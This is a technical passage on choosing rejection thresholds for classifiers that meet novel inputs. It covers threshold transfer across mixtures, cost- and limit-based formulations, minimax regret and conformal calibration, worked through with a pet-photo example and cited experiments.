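Researchers often compare rejection methods by the area under a curve, such as the risk–coverage curve, which plots the failure rate against the share of inputs accepted. A smaller area is better. They draw the curve by varying the threshold on the test data itself, so the area cannot show how badly a threshold chosen on other data would do.

Suppose the new camera's only effect were to add 0.1 to the combined score of every photograph. The order of the scores and the area would stay the same. But with a weight of 0.02, group C's score would rise from 0.125 to 0.225, and the old threshold of 0.2 would reject it.

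Narasimhan and colleagues set a new threshold or cost parameter for every rejection rate and then combine the results. Li and colleagues use two thresholds and take the pair with the lowest failure rate at each level of known acceptance. Finding that pair requires the test labels, and they describe the resulting area as an optimistic bound. Such areas help judge how well a score ranks inputs, but they do not show whether its threshold will transfer.

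The F1 score does depend on a particular threshold. Li and colleagues define precision as the fraction of accepted inputs that are known and correctly classified, and recall as the fraction of all known inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In terms of the three rates, it works out as

F1 = 2·a_K·(1−e) / (1 + a_K + π/(1−π)·a_N)

F1 falls as the share of novel inputs grows, unless a_N is zero, even if the classifier treats every kind of input as before. The threshold with the highest F1 also depends on the share. The table uses the combined score with a weight of 0.2, which ranks the groups A, B, C, D, so raising the threshold accepts them one by one in that order.

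| Accepted groups | F1 at 0% novel | F1 at 10% novel | F1 at 30% novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.807 | 0.804 | 0.797 |
| A and B | 0.869 | 0.859 | **0.832** |
| A, B and C | 0.911 | **0.886** | 0.822 |
| All four | **0.914** | 0.866 | 0.753 |

Tuning for F1 gives a different threshold at each of these shares, and none of them minimizes cost at the pet example's prices. F1 doesn't account for the price of a referral, so tuning for it favours answering inputs in group B even though the classifier gets 30% of them wrong.

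### Two thresholds tuned on one novel dataset

Li and colleagues tested directly whether thresholds transfer to a different mixture. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and chose thresholds for its top softmax probability and for ReAct, a novelty score. They tuned these thresholds with held-out CIFAR-100 images as known inputs and CIFAR-10 images as novel ones, then applied them to the CIFAR-100 test set mixed with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For comparison, they also searched for the best thresholds on that test mixture, which an operator without test labels could not do. The F1 values are out of 100.

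| Score | F1 on the tuning mixture | F1 on the test mixture, same thresholds | F1 on the test mixture, best thresholds | Lost in transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability alone | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 | 2.8 |
| ReAct alone | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 5.4 |
| Both | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 | 5.9 |

The gap between 31.9 and 26.0 measures the F1 lost by using a threshold on a different mixture, since both figures come from the same test images and only the thresholds differ. The drop from 33.2 to 26.0 does not isolate that loss, because F1 itself depends on the mixture.

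When thresholds chosen on one mixture were used on another, the pair of thresholds still beat either single threshold, but its F1 also fell the most. Li and colleagues emphasize the first result and conclude that using two scores narrows the gap between tuning and deployment. However, using thresholds from the wrong mixture lowered the pair's F1 by 5.9 points, while adding a second score improved F1 by only 1.1 to 1.6 points on the test mixture. With thresholds from the wrong mixture, the pair did worse than ReAct alone, or even the top probability alone, with a well-chosen threshold.

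The thresholds tuned on CIFAR-10 were too strict. With both scores in use, the system accepted an image only if its top probability was at least 0.927, whereas the best value on the test mixture was 0.371. Everyday objects from CIFAR-10 are hard to tell from the known classes, so tuning on them produced strict thresholds. The system then rejected known images that it could have answered safely when the novel inputs were handwritten digits. An operator who tuned on digits and then met everyday objects would probably have thresholds that were too loose. The experiment covers one classifier, one pair of scores and one direction of change, so the size of the loss may differ in other cases.

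### Thresholds for counting plankton

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a threshold, varying the share and kind of novelty separately. Their classifiers identify the organism in each image or reject the image as "unknown", and ecologists use the results to estimate how common each organism is. Chen and colleagues measured the distortion of these estimates as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares of each category, including "unknown". The distortion is 0 for a perfect estimate and 1 when the estimate and the truth have no categories in common.

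The test streams were artificial communities of 500 images, drawn from the collections in controlled proportions. The novel share was 0, 10, 20 or 40%, and in some communities a few organisms dominated or rare ones were more common than usual. The novel categories used for choosing thresholds were different from those in the test. With the top softmax probability as the score, the average distortion on the test communities was:

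| How the threshold was chosen | ZooScan | IFCB | ZooLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of known images | 0.135 | 0.154 | 0.121 |
| Highest F1 for detecting novel images | 0.498 | 0.271 | 0.153 |
| Reject 95% of novel images | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.522 |
| Lowest distortion on validation communities | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.120 |

The two rules aimed at detecting novel images did much worse, because they also removed many known organisms from the count. On ZooScan, the threshold with the highest detection F1 accepted only 43% of the known test images, compared with 92% for the threshold tuned on communities.

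The effect of the novel share π on this measure follows from the acceptance rates a_K and a_N. The system wrongly removes a fraction (1−π)·(1−a_K) of all images from the known categories and wrongly adds a fraction π·a_N to them. If it names every accepted known image correctly, the distortion is at most the larger of these two fractions. At a 10% novel share, rejecting 30% of the known images removes 0.27, and accepting every novel image would add only 0.10. At a 40% share the figures are 0.18 and 0.40, so the case for a stricter threshold is much stronger.

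The rule that rejects 95% of novel images also transferred poorly. On ZooScan, a threshold that rejected 95% of the novel test images would have rejected about 31% of the known ones. The distortion was 0.695, almost all of it from undercounting known organisms, so the threshold in use must have rejected far more than 31% of them. The novel categories available for tuning were probably harder to detect than those in the test, which made the threshold much stricter than it needed to be.

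The more detailed ZooScan results separate the effect of the share of novel inputs from the effect of their kind. Chen and colleagues chose one threshold by its average distortion over many validation communities and compared it with two others. One came from whichever simple rule turned out best in each setting. The other was the best possible threshold for that setting, which an operator could find only with test labels.

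| Novel images in the community | Novel share | Best simple rule | Tuned on validation communities | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In their usual proportions | 20% | 0.068 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| In their usual proportions | 40% | 0.148 | 0.110 | 0.053 |
| Bubbles and fibres | 10% | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Bubbles and fibres | 20% | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.022 |
| Bubbles and fibres | 40% | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.021 |

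The first two rows differ only in the share. The tuned threshold is close to the best possible one at a 20% share, but in the 40% communities its distortion is twice that of the best threshold on the same score. The operator could not have identified that better threshold from the average over all shares.

The validation communities that contained novel images had no bubbles or fibres. The tuned threshold still did well when 10% of the images were novel, but at 20% and 40% it did worse than the best simple rule. The gaps are small in absolute terms, and the best simple rule was chosen in hindsight, which somewhat favours the simple rules.

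The share and kind of novel images also changed together in one comparison. When Chen and colleagues sampled images in the proportions of the validation and test collections, about 10% of the validation images were novel, compared with 71% of the test images, most of which came from a single unfamiliar organism. They report that thresholds chosen on the validation images did not transfer well to the test images. They created all these communities by resampling existing images, so the study does not cover drift in the known organisms or the camera.

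### Training on the wrong kind of novelty

The novelty score, like the threshold, can depend on the mixture. Narasimhan and colleagues compared their method, which learns from a "wild" sample, with others, most of which use only known images. The known images came from CIFAR-100. They used the same weighted failure rate as in their ImageNet tests. It is an area under a risk–coverage curve, so lower is better and no threshold is carried over from one mixture to another.

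When the novel part of the wild sample came from a general collection of images and the test used other novel datasets, the method that learned from the wild sample had the lowest area in only 3 of 10 comparisons. When the novel images in the wild sample came from the same dataset as those in the test, it had the lowest area in 5 of 7. With LSUN, a set of photographs of rooms and buildings, as the novel test data, this method scored 0.243 after training on the general collection and 0.209 after training on LSUN. The best method that used only known images scored 0.226 both times, so learning from the wild sample hurt in the first case and helped in the second.

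Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the difference to poor estimates of the novelty ratio when the training and test novelty differ. That is plausible, but the wild sample was also 90% novel in the first set-up and only 10% novel in the second. Comparisons within a set-up are safer than comparisons across set-ups, because even the top probability, which does not use the wild sample, scored 0.392 on a resized version of LSUN in one run and 0.291 in another.

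They also varied the novel share of the test set while keeping the wild sample at 90% novel. The table gives the lowest area that any method reached on each novel dataset.

| Novel test images | 25% novel | 50% novel | 75% novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.111 | 0.204 | 0.377 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.164 | 0.286 | 0.457 |
| LSUN | 0.128 | 0.226 | 0.397 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.099 | 0.187 | 0.351 |
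| Textures | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.414 |

The figures roughly triple between a 25% and a 75% share, mainly because a stream with more novel images offers more chances to accept one. The ranking of the methods hardly changes. The same method was best at all three shares on every dataset except the textures, where two methods were nearly level. The kind of novelty affected which method was best far more than the share did. An operator could therefore choose a good score using a test set with the wrong share, but would need to adjust the threshold afterwards.

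### Tuning on stand-ins

Many operators have no novel inputs from deployment, so they use stand-ins. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) proposed using the known inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which avoids having to collect or generate novel ones. Their network outputs an answer and a confidence value c between 0 and 1. Training blends the right answer into the network's prediction in proportion to 1−c and adds a penalty of −log(c), so the network does best if it gives a low c only where it would otherwise be wrong. The system treats an input as novel if c is at or below a threshold, and DeVries and Taylor warn that small changes in the threshold can make a large difference.

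Misclassified known inputs are a natural stand-in for novel inputs because both should receive low confidence, but the two groups are distributed differently. An input x is r(x)/r̄ times as probable among misclassified known inputs as among known inputs in general, where r̄ is the overall error rate. Using misclassified inputs as the stand-in therefore replaces the novelty ratio g(x) with r(x)/r̄, which depends on x only through r(x).

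The pet classifier's overall error rate on known photographs is 8.6%, so the ratio for group C is 0.05/0.086 = 0.58, while the true g is 3.75. An operator who relied on the stand-ins would estimate that accepting groups A and C lets in 21% of novel photographs, when it actually lets in 35%. They would also keep answering group C until the novel share reached 25.6%, instead of stopping at 5.1%.

With other scores, the error can go the other way. In the experiments by Xia and Bouganis described earlier, the energy score accepted misclassified known images twice as often as novel ones, so tuning it on misclassified images would have made the threshold stricter than necessary. The two rates were much closer for the top softmax probability, so misclassified images would have been more accurate stand-ins for novel ones. A good classifier also makes few mistakes to tune on. The ZooScan classifier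 was right on 96.55% of 6,030 known images, which leaves about 208 mistakes.

The other common stand-in is a novel dataset that the operator picks, like CIFAR-10 in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Its images are at least novel, but they may be easier or harder to detect than the ones that arrive. In the pet example, with a 10% novel share, an operator who uses furniture photographs as the novel inputs to test the rule that accepts A and C would expect a 3% failure rate, but the rate would be 10% if the novel photographs that arrived were of foxes and wolves.

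Pooling several datasets makes it less likely that the threshold suits only one of them. DeVries and Taylor tested one threshold on five sets of images together because they considered this test closest to real use. The novel acceptance rate on such a pool is an average weighted by the size of each dataset. Their sets had between 8,925 and 10,000 images each, so each counted about equally, and there is no reason to expect the same balance in a deployment. One of their measures also gives equal weight to the rate of rejected known inputs and the rate of accepted novel ones, as if half the stream were novel and both mistakes were equally serious.

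Liang and colleagues point out that most work on selective classification, including their own, does not settle how to build the set of examples used to choose the threshold. Li and colleagues suggest generating artificial images for this set. Generated images could cover kinds of novelty that no existing dataset contains, but the operator would still have to choose how many of each kind to generate, and the threshold would depend on that choice.

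## Choosing a threshold without knowing the share

The operator of the pet classifier may not know what share of tomorrow's photographs will be novel. The cost-based rule then cannot be used, because its weight contains π. The operator can instead set targets that do not depend on π, such as accepting at least 80% of known photographs, or assume a range for π and choose the rule whose worst-case harm over that range is smallest.

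### Limits on the two acceptance rates

In 2023, Franc and colleagues proposed the bounded TPR–FPR model, where TPR is the known acceptance rate a_K and FPR is the novel acceptance rate a_N. The operator sets a minimum for a_K and a maximum for a_N, and the best rule within those limits is the one with the lowest error rate e on accepted known inputs. None of these three rates depends on π, so the best rule is the same at every share. It again rejects x when r(x) + w·g(x) exceeds a threshold, but there is no formula for the weight and threshold, which depend on the two limits and the distributions.

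Suppose the pet classifier must accept at least 80% of known photographs and at most 20% of novel ones. Accepting groups A and B satisfies both limits, with an error rate of 8.2%. Accepting all of A, a random 37.5% of B and a random 31.25% of C meets both limits exactly and lowers the error rate to 4.7%. This rule uses a weight of 0.083, which gives B and C the same score, 0.3625, and sets the threshold at that score. The random draw matters only because the example has just four groups. In a real stream, hardly any input lands exactly on the threshold.

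Some pairs of limits are impossible to meet. No rule for the pet classifier accepts 80% of known photographs and fewer than 12.5% of novel ones. Ranking by r alone does much worse. To accept 80% of known photographs, it has to accept A, C and a tenth of B, which lets in 36.5% of novel photographs. Franc and colleagues advise choosing limits after plotting the pairs of rates that a score can reach. Making this plot requires a sample of novel inputs.

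Their image experiments show how hard it is to choose the novel limit in advance. They fixed the known minimum at 80% and set the novel maximum separately for each dataset, at the highest rate any compared method reached. This maximum ranged from 8% to 29%. A limit this loose had little effect on the result. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the top softmax probability had the same error rate on accepted images, 0.676%, for all three novel datasets.

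### One limit and a price

The 2024 paper by Franc and colleagues replaces the limit on novel inputs with a price. Its SCOD problem is to minimise

(1−α)·e + α·a_N

while accepting at least a fraction t of known inputs. The operator chooses t and the relative price α, which lies between 0 and 1. The best weight now has a formula:

w = α·t/(1−α)

The derivation takes three steps.

1. Some best rule accepts exactly a fraction t of known inputs. If a rule accepts more, the operator can reject a random part of everything it accepts. The error rate e stays the same, because the accepted known inputs keep the same make-up, and a_N falls.
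2. When a_K equals t, e is the sum of p_K(x)·r(x) over the accepted inputs, divided by t, and a_N is the sum of p_K(x)·g(x). The objective is therefore (1−α)/t times the sum of p_K(x)·[r(x) + w·g(x)], with w as above.
3. Every accepted input contributes its combined score, weighted by how common it is among known inputs. The cheapest way to accept a fraction t of known inputs is to take those with the lowest scores.

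The threshold is then the score below which a fraction t of known inputs fall, and the operator can find it from held-out known examples.

For the pet classifier with t = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the weight is 0.8. Group A scores 0.077, B 0.90, C 3.05 and D 20.4, so the rule accepts A and half of B. It misclassifies 5.5% of the known photographs it accepts, and it accepts 12.5% of novel ones. If α is below 0.094, C ranks ahead of B, and the rule accepts A, C and a tenth of B. It then misclassifies only 3.0% of the known photographs it accepts, but it accepts 36.5% of novel ones.

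Narasimhan and colleagues describe a related formulation by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, which minimises a_N subject to limits on rejected known inputs and on errors. An operator can use unlabelled deployment inputs to compare rules on this objective. The system accepts a fraction (1−π)·a_K + π·a_N of the stream, so if two rules have the same a_K, the one that accepts less of the stream has the lower a_N, whatever π is. In a stream with 10% novel photographs, the rule that takes A and half of B accepts 73.3% of the stream, and the rule that takes A, C and a tenth of B accepts 75.7%. Both accept 80% of known photographs, so the operator can tell, without knowing π, that the second accepts more novel ones. The comparison is unreliable if the known inputs have drifted, because the two rules may then accept different fractions of them.

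### Objectives that contain the share

When π is known, Franc and colleagues suggest that a limit on precision may suit the operator better than a limit on a_N. Precision here is the fraction of accepted inputs that are known:

precision = (1−π)·a_K / ((1−π)·a_K + π·a_N)

The bounded precision–recall model sets a minimum for precision and a minimum for recall, or a_K. If the operator wants precision of at least 95% and the system accepts 78% of known photographs, a_N can be at most 36.9% when 10% of the stream is novel, and at most 9.6% when 30% is novel. At a 1% share, the system could accept every novel photograph and still meet the precision minimum. The rule that accepts A and C keeps precision above 95% up to a novel share of 10.5%, and the rule that accepts only A does so up to 42.4%.

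In the synthetic example from 2023, where a quarter of inputs are novel, requiring 90% precision at 70% recall allows a_N to reach 23.3%. Replacing the 20% limit on a_N with this precision requirement lowered the best error rate from 13.3% to 12.9%. If a large enough share of inputs had been novel, the same requirement would have been stricter than the 20% limit.

A rejection budget also involves the share. Write P_K and P_N for fractions of known and of novel inputs, c for the relative cost of accepting a novel input, and b for the budget. Narasimhan and colleagues minimise

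(1−c)·P_K(accepted and wrong) + c·P_N(accepted)

subject to

(1−π)·P_K(rejected) + π·P_N(rejected) ≤ b

The share appears only in the constraint. As noted earlier, the budget acts as a price λ on every rejection, added to the objective. Since P_N(rejected) equals 1 − P_N(accepted), the total becomes

(1−c)·P_K(accepted and wrong) + λ(1−π)·P_K(rejected) + (c−λπ)·P_N(accepted) + λ(π−b)

The last term is the same for every rule. Comparing acceptance with rejection at a single x, as for the cost-based rule, gives the condition for rejecting:

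(1−c)·r(x) + (c−λπ)·g(x) > λ(1−π)

The right λ is the smallest value that keeps rejections within the budget. The appendix by Narasimhan and colleagues swaps the main text's names for the two multipliers, so c_in multiplies the accepted novel inputs and c_out multiplies the rejected known ones. A reader who copies the appendix's constants into the main rule would apply each penalty to the wrong kind of input.

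A rejection budget can force the system to answer novel inputs. Suppose 30% of 1,000 photographs are novel and the system can reject at most 20%. It must accept at least 800 photographs, but only 700 are known. Even with a perfect classifier and novelty detector, it answers at least 100 of the 300 novel photographs, so the failure rate among accepted photographs is at least 12.5%. Whenever the novel share π exceeds the budget b, accepted novel inputs make up at least π−b of the stream.

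The actual pet classifier does worse than this minimum. With c = 0.5, the best rule within the budget rejects D and a quarter of C. Under this rule, the classifier answers 128 novel photographs and gets 54 known ones wrong, a failure rate of 22.7%.

### Limiting known rejections or all rejections

Franc and colleagues prefer the limit on known inputs because the novel share is unknown in practice and often changes, so a rule that depends on it is unsuitable for a changing stream. The known limit also gives a closed formula for the weight, whereas a budget requires a search. Narasimhan and colleagues work from an unlabelled mixture and a set of inputs that are certainly known, and they use the mixture's estimated novel share in the budget. Franc and colleagues' claim that learning the best rule under a budget requires a clean sample of novel inputs is therefore too strong. The search also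 takes little computation, because the probabilities need estimating only once and the operator can then try several values of λ.

Narasimhan and colleagues call the total rejection rate a more intuitive quantity for a practitioner to limit. A budget is practical because the people who handle rejected inputs have limited time. Reviewers who can check 200 photographs a day cannot check 400 when more foxes arrive. The table compares the two objectives on the pet classifier. One rule accepts 80% of known photographs (with α = 0.5), and the other is the best rule for a 20% budget (with c = 0.5), recalculated for each share of novel photographs.

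| Novel share | 80% of known accepted: rejected | 80% of known accepted: failure rate | 20% budget: known accepted | 20% budget: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.7% | 5.6% | 80.7% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 26.8% | 7.1% | 86.9% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 40.3% | 11.4% | 96.0% | 22.7% |

Under the known limit, most of the extra novel photographs go to the reviewers, whose workload nearly doubles. Under the budget, the system answers more of them instead of rejecting them. If rejected photographs can wait, the known limit is safer, because the operator can see a growing queue at once but not the extra failures. If rejected photographs are useless unless reviewed promptly, the operator has to stay within the reviewers' capacity and accept the failures.

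The budget rule in the table assumes that the operator knows π. A threshold that rejects exactly 20% of the stream at a 10% share rejects 33.8% at a 30% share. An operator who doesn't know π can still keep to the budget by counting rejections and adjusting the threshold, which requires no labels. Counting rejections isn't enough to set the weight, because the weight contains both λ and π.

### How far the rules are independent of the share

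The best rule for the SCOD problem is the same at every share of novel inputs, but its failure rate rises with the share, from 5.6% at a 1% share to 11.4% at a 30% share in the table. An operator who has promised a failure rate of at most 8% can keep that promise only while the share is below 14.8%.

Choosing α can also depend on the share. The cost-based weight is (ε2−ε3)·π/(1−π), and the SCOD weight is α·t/(1−α). At the pet example's prices, with t = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the two weights are equal when the share π is 44%. If only 1% of photographs are novel, α = 0.5 gives novelty about 80 times the weight that the prices justify, and the matching α would be 0.0125. An operator who pays for each mistake therefore needs π to choose α, while one who wants to limit the fraction of novel inputs that get through, however many arrive, has a reason to fix it.

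Even when a rule doesn't depend on the share, its results depend on the kind of novelty. The rule that accepts A and half of B lets in 12.5% of novel photographs under the original mix, 2.5% with far novelty and 55% with near novelty. With α = 0.5 it is the best rule in all three cases, but at a 10% share its failure rate is 5.8% with far novelty and 12.2% with near novelty. The bounded TPR–FPR model's limits, which require accepting at least 80% of known photographs and at most 20% of novel ones, can't both be met with near novelty, because any rule that accepts 80% of known photographs also accepts at least 55% of novel ones.

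Finding the best rule also requires g(x), which cannot be learned from known inputs alone. Franc and colleagues measured how much a good estimate of g helps an ImageNet classifier. For each of two datasets of novel inputs, they learned g from one half and tested on the other, which they say is impossible in practice. SSB-Hard contains near novelty, with 49,000 images from 980 categories that the classifier does not know. The other dataset contains far novelty, in the form of textures such as stripes and wrinkles. The figures are values of the SCOD objective with α = 0.5, in percent, averaged over all minimum acceptance rates t, and lower is better.

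| Score | SSB-Hard | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability alone | 17.47 | 12.15 |
| Best listed combination with an existing novelty score | 16.99 | 6.95 |
| Combined score, learned g, weight from the formula | 6.10 | 4.48 |
| Combined score, learned g, weight tuned on the test data | 5.88 | 4.23 |

Setting the weight by the formula works almost as well as tuning it on the test data. The choice of g matters much more. On SSB-Hard, existing novelty scores computed without any novel images barely help, while the learned g cuts the objective by almost two thirds. An operator who has only known inputs can therefore set the threshold for a chosen t exactly by the formula and still rank the inputs badly.

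### Comparing rules over a range of shares

The operator may know something about π without knowing its value, for example that it never exceeds a half. Research on two-class classifiers offers tools for this situation, which also arises in problems such as fraud detection, where the frequency of fraud and the cost of missing it are both uncertain. Drummond and Holte (2006), in *Cost Curves*, plot a classifier's expected cost against a single quantity between 0 and 1 that combines the class frequencies with the costs of mistakes. Each classifier is a straight line, and the lowest line at any point on the horizontal axis belongs to the best classifier there. Holte explains in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised* that the plot shows when one classifier significantly outperforms another, even if the costs and frequencies are unknown.

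The cost of each of the pet classifier's fixed rules is also a straight line in π. Only three rules ever have the lowest cost: accepting A and C, accepting only A, and accepting nothing. The operator can discard the rest without knowing π.

Provost and Fawcett use an ROC plot for the same purpose in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. The ROC plot shows one acceptance rate against the other, and their method draws the convex hull of the classifiers' points. Only classifiers on the hull can be best for some combination of costs and class frequencies. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), a classifier whose hull dominates another's also has the lower envelope of cost lines.

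That correspondence holds for two-class problems, but rejection with a fallible classifier is not quite a two-class problem. On an ROC plot of known against novel acceptance, accepting A and B (90% and 20%) is better on both axes than accepting A and C (78% and 35%). The hull would therefore exclude the rule that accepts A and C, although that rule has the lowest cost at every novel share below 5.1%. This happens because the plot counts every accepted known photograph as a success, including the 30% in group B that the classifier gets wrong. The operator should instead compare rules by their costs per known and per novel input, which include those errors.

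### The worst case, by cost and by regret

Under minimax cost, the operator chooses the rule whose highest cost over the range of shares is lowest. Minimax regret applies the same criterion to regret, which is a rule's cost at a given share π minus the lowest cost that any rule reaches at that share.

A rule's cost is a straight line in π, so it is highest at one end of the range. The lowest reachable cost is concave in π, so subtracting it from the rule's cost leaves a convex curve, which is also highest at an end. The operator therefore needs to check only the smallest and largest plausible shares.

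For π between 0 and 50%, accepting A and C has its highest regret at 50%, where it costs 0.212 per photograph and accepting only A costs 0.070, a regret of 0.142. Accepting only A has its highest regret at a share of zero, where it costs 0.089 and the best choice costs 0.073, a regret of 0.016. Rejecting everything has a regret of 0.177 at a share of zero. Accepting only A therefore has the lowest maximum regret and the lowest maximum cost.

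The two criteria can disagree when the range is narrower.

| Range of π | Highest cost, A and C | Highest cost, only A | Highest regret, A and C | Highest regret, only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | 0.087 | 0.089 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 0 to 8% | 0.095 | 0.089 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| 0 to 20% | 0.128 | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| 0 to 50% | 0.212 | 0.089 | 0.142 | 0.016 |

Minimax cost switches to accepting only A once the range of possible shares extends beyond 5.8%, and minimax regret switches at 10.1%. For a range of 0 to 8%, the minimax cost choice raises the cost by 0.016 on a stream without novel inputs and lowers it by 0.009 on a stream with 8%. Regret is the better guide here because it counts only the costs that some rule could have avoided.

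A random choice between rules can do slightly better than any single one. If the system always accepts A and accepts 12% of group C, its average cost is 0.087 for known and novel photographs alike, and therefore at every share. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* calls a rule with equal average costs for each class an equalizer, and notes that it is the minimax rule when it maximizes the Bayes risk, the lowest cost that any rule can reach at a given share. In the pet example, the Bayes risk peaks at 0.087 when the share is 5.1%, so the minimax operator in effect prepares for the share that makes the problem hardest. If the aim is instead to minimize the highest regret over shares from 0 to 50%, the best mixture accepts 10% of C and lowers that regret from 0.016 to 0.014, which hardly justifies treating identical photographs differently.

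Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, trained a neural network to apply the regret criterion to ordinary classification, where the class frequencies and costs assumed in training may not hold in use. The task is simpler with a reject option, because only the rejection rule depends on π.

### When the worst case is too cautious

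A worst-case rule ignores how likely each share is. Suppose the share is 1% on 95 days out of 100 and 50% on the other five. Minimax regret over the whole range accepts only A, but the average cost over the 100 days is 0.088 per photograph for accepting only A and 0.083 for accepting A and C. Because each cost is linear in π, the average depends only on the average share, which is 3.45% here and below the 5.1% switch point. An operator with even rough probabilities for different shares can therefore minimise average cost using only the mean share, as long as each day brings about the same number of photographs and the kind of novelty stays the same. The worst-case rule makes sense if a single bad day would do lasting damage that the average does not capture.

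If the range allowed for the novel share is too wide, the classifier can become useless. With near novelty, accepting only A lets in 40% of the foxes and wolves. If the operator allows any share from 0 to 100%, the single rule with the lowest worst-case cost is to reject everything, at 0.25. That is nearly three times what accepting only A would cost on a stream without novel photographs. Capping the share at 30% makes the classifier useful again, because accepting only A then costs at most 0.182.

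*Minimax Classifier with Box Constraint on the Priors* (Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre, 2020) builds such limits into the method. It is aimed at medical uses, where experts supply lower and upper bounds on the frequency of each class. The classifier then minimizes the worst-case risk within those bounds. For rejection, the upper bound on π matters most, and a clinic that has run the classifier for some time may be able to supply one.

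All of these regrets are also calculated as if the novel acceptance rates were known. If the novelty is near, the highest regret of accepting only A, over shares from 0 to 50%, rises from 0.016 to 0.12. That is still lower than the highest regret of accepting A and C or of rejecting everything, but an operator who had allowed only for uncertainty about the share would have underestimated the highest regret by a factor of more than seven.

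## Conformal thresholds calibrated on known inputs

An operator who wants to accept at least 95% of known photographs must choose a threshold from a limited number of examples. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using the ranks of the scores of held-out known examples. This limits the fraction of known inputs that the system rejects, for any score, any distribution of known inputs and any share of novel inputs.

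### Setting the threshold

In split conformal calibration, the operator keeps n known inputs out of training. Let α be the largest fraction of known inputs that the system may reject. (This α is a rejection rate, not the relative price that Franc and colleagues call α.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the classifier and fix the score s(x) without the n held-out inputs.
2. Compute the scores of the held-out inputs and sort them from lowest to highest.
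3. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Reject any new input whose score is above the threshold.

With n = 999 and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, and 49 held-out scores lie above it. The held-out inputs do not need class labels, but the operator must be sure that none of them is novel.

The proof assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. When a new known input's score is ranked together with the 999 held-out scores, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the 950th smallest held-out score only if its rank is 951 or higher, which has a probability of 50/1,000, or 5%. In general the chance is (n+1−k)/(n+1), which is at most α because k is at least (n+1)(1−α).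 Ties can only lower this chance, since the system accepts an input whose score equals the threshold.

If n is too small, k is larger than n and no held-out score can serve as the threshold. The operator needs at least 19 held-out inputs for α = 5% and 99 for α = 1%.

The proof compares known inputs only with other known inputs, so the bound is the same whether 1% or 50% of the stream is novel. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives the precise assumption for mixed streams, which is that the known inputs in the stream are exchangeable with the held-out ones, given the novel inputs. Drift breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, the rule rejected 22% of known photographs before the new camera was introduced and 35% afterward.

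### The rejection rate for one calibration set

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that, when no scores are tied, the fraction of known inputs the system rejects with a given calibration set follows a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1. Its parameters are ℓ and n+1−ℓ, where ℓ is (n+1)α rounded down. For n = 999 and α = 5%, they are 50 and 950, which gives a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

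| Held-out inputs | Range of the true rejection rate for 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|
| 99 | 2.0% to 9.0% |
| 999 | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 9,999 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

The relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), so stricter targets need more data. Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 held-out inputs, a threshold meant to reject 1% of known inputs may well reject more than 1.5%.

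An operator who wants more certainty can choose a higher threshold. With 999 held-out inputs, taking the 959th smallest score instead of the 950th keeps the true rejection rate of known inputs at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. However, the system then accepts more novel inputs.

This correction works for one value of α fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues also derive a bound that holds at every threshold at once, so operators can look at the scores before choosing one. With 1,000 held-out inputs, if about 2.5% of their scores exceed the chosen threshold, the bound guarantees with 90% confidence that a new known input has at most a 3.8% chance of exceeding it.

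### What the bound leaves out

The conformal bound limits needless referrals but not how many novel inputs the system accepts. For example, a score drawn at random satisfies the bound, yet it rejects just 5% of both known and novel inputs.

For the pet classifier, the combined score with a weight of 0.2 ranks the groups A, B, C, D. Groups A and B hold 90% of known photographs, and C brings the total to 98%, so the 950th of 999 scores almost certainly belongs to C. The system therefore accepts A, B and C and rejects D. It rejects 2% of known photographs instead of 5% because every photograph in C has the same score. All three kinds of novelty below are compatible with this threshold and the same bound.

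| Kind of novelty | Novel photographs accepted | Failure rate at a 10% share | Failure rate at a 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 10% | 9.0% | 11.8% |
| Original mix | 50% | 12.9% | 24.5% |
| Near | 90% | 16.5% | 34.0% |

When no photographs are novel, the failure rate is 8.0%. A larger α would lower the threshold and let in fewer novel photographs, but the held-out scores do not show how many fewer.

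### Bounding wrong answers

Since a wrong answer costs the pet classifier's operator four times as much as a needless referral, the operator may prefer to limit the fraction of known inputs that the system both accepts and misclassifies. Conformal risk control, a generalisation of split conformal calibration, does this with labelled held-out inputs. The operator lists candidate thresholds in advance and picks the highest one for which

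(held-out inputs accepted and misclassified + 1) / (n+1) ≤ α

With n = 999 and α = 5%, this allows at most 49 such mistakes. If the operator could also see whether the new input would be a mistake, they could pick the highest threshold at which mistakes make up at most α of all n+1 inputs. The new input is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its chance of being a mistake at that threshold would be at most α. The operator's actual threshold cannot be higher, because the "+1" counts the new input as a mistake in advance. A lower threshold can only remove mistakes, so the bound holds for the actual threshold too.

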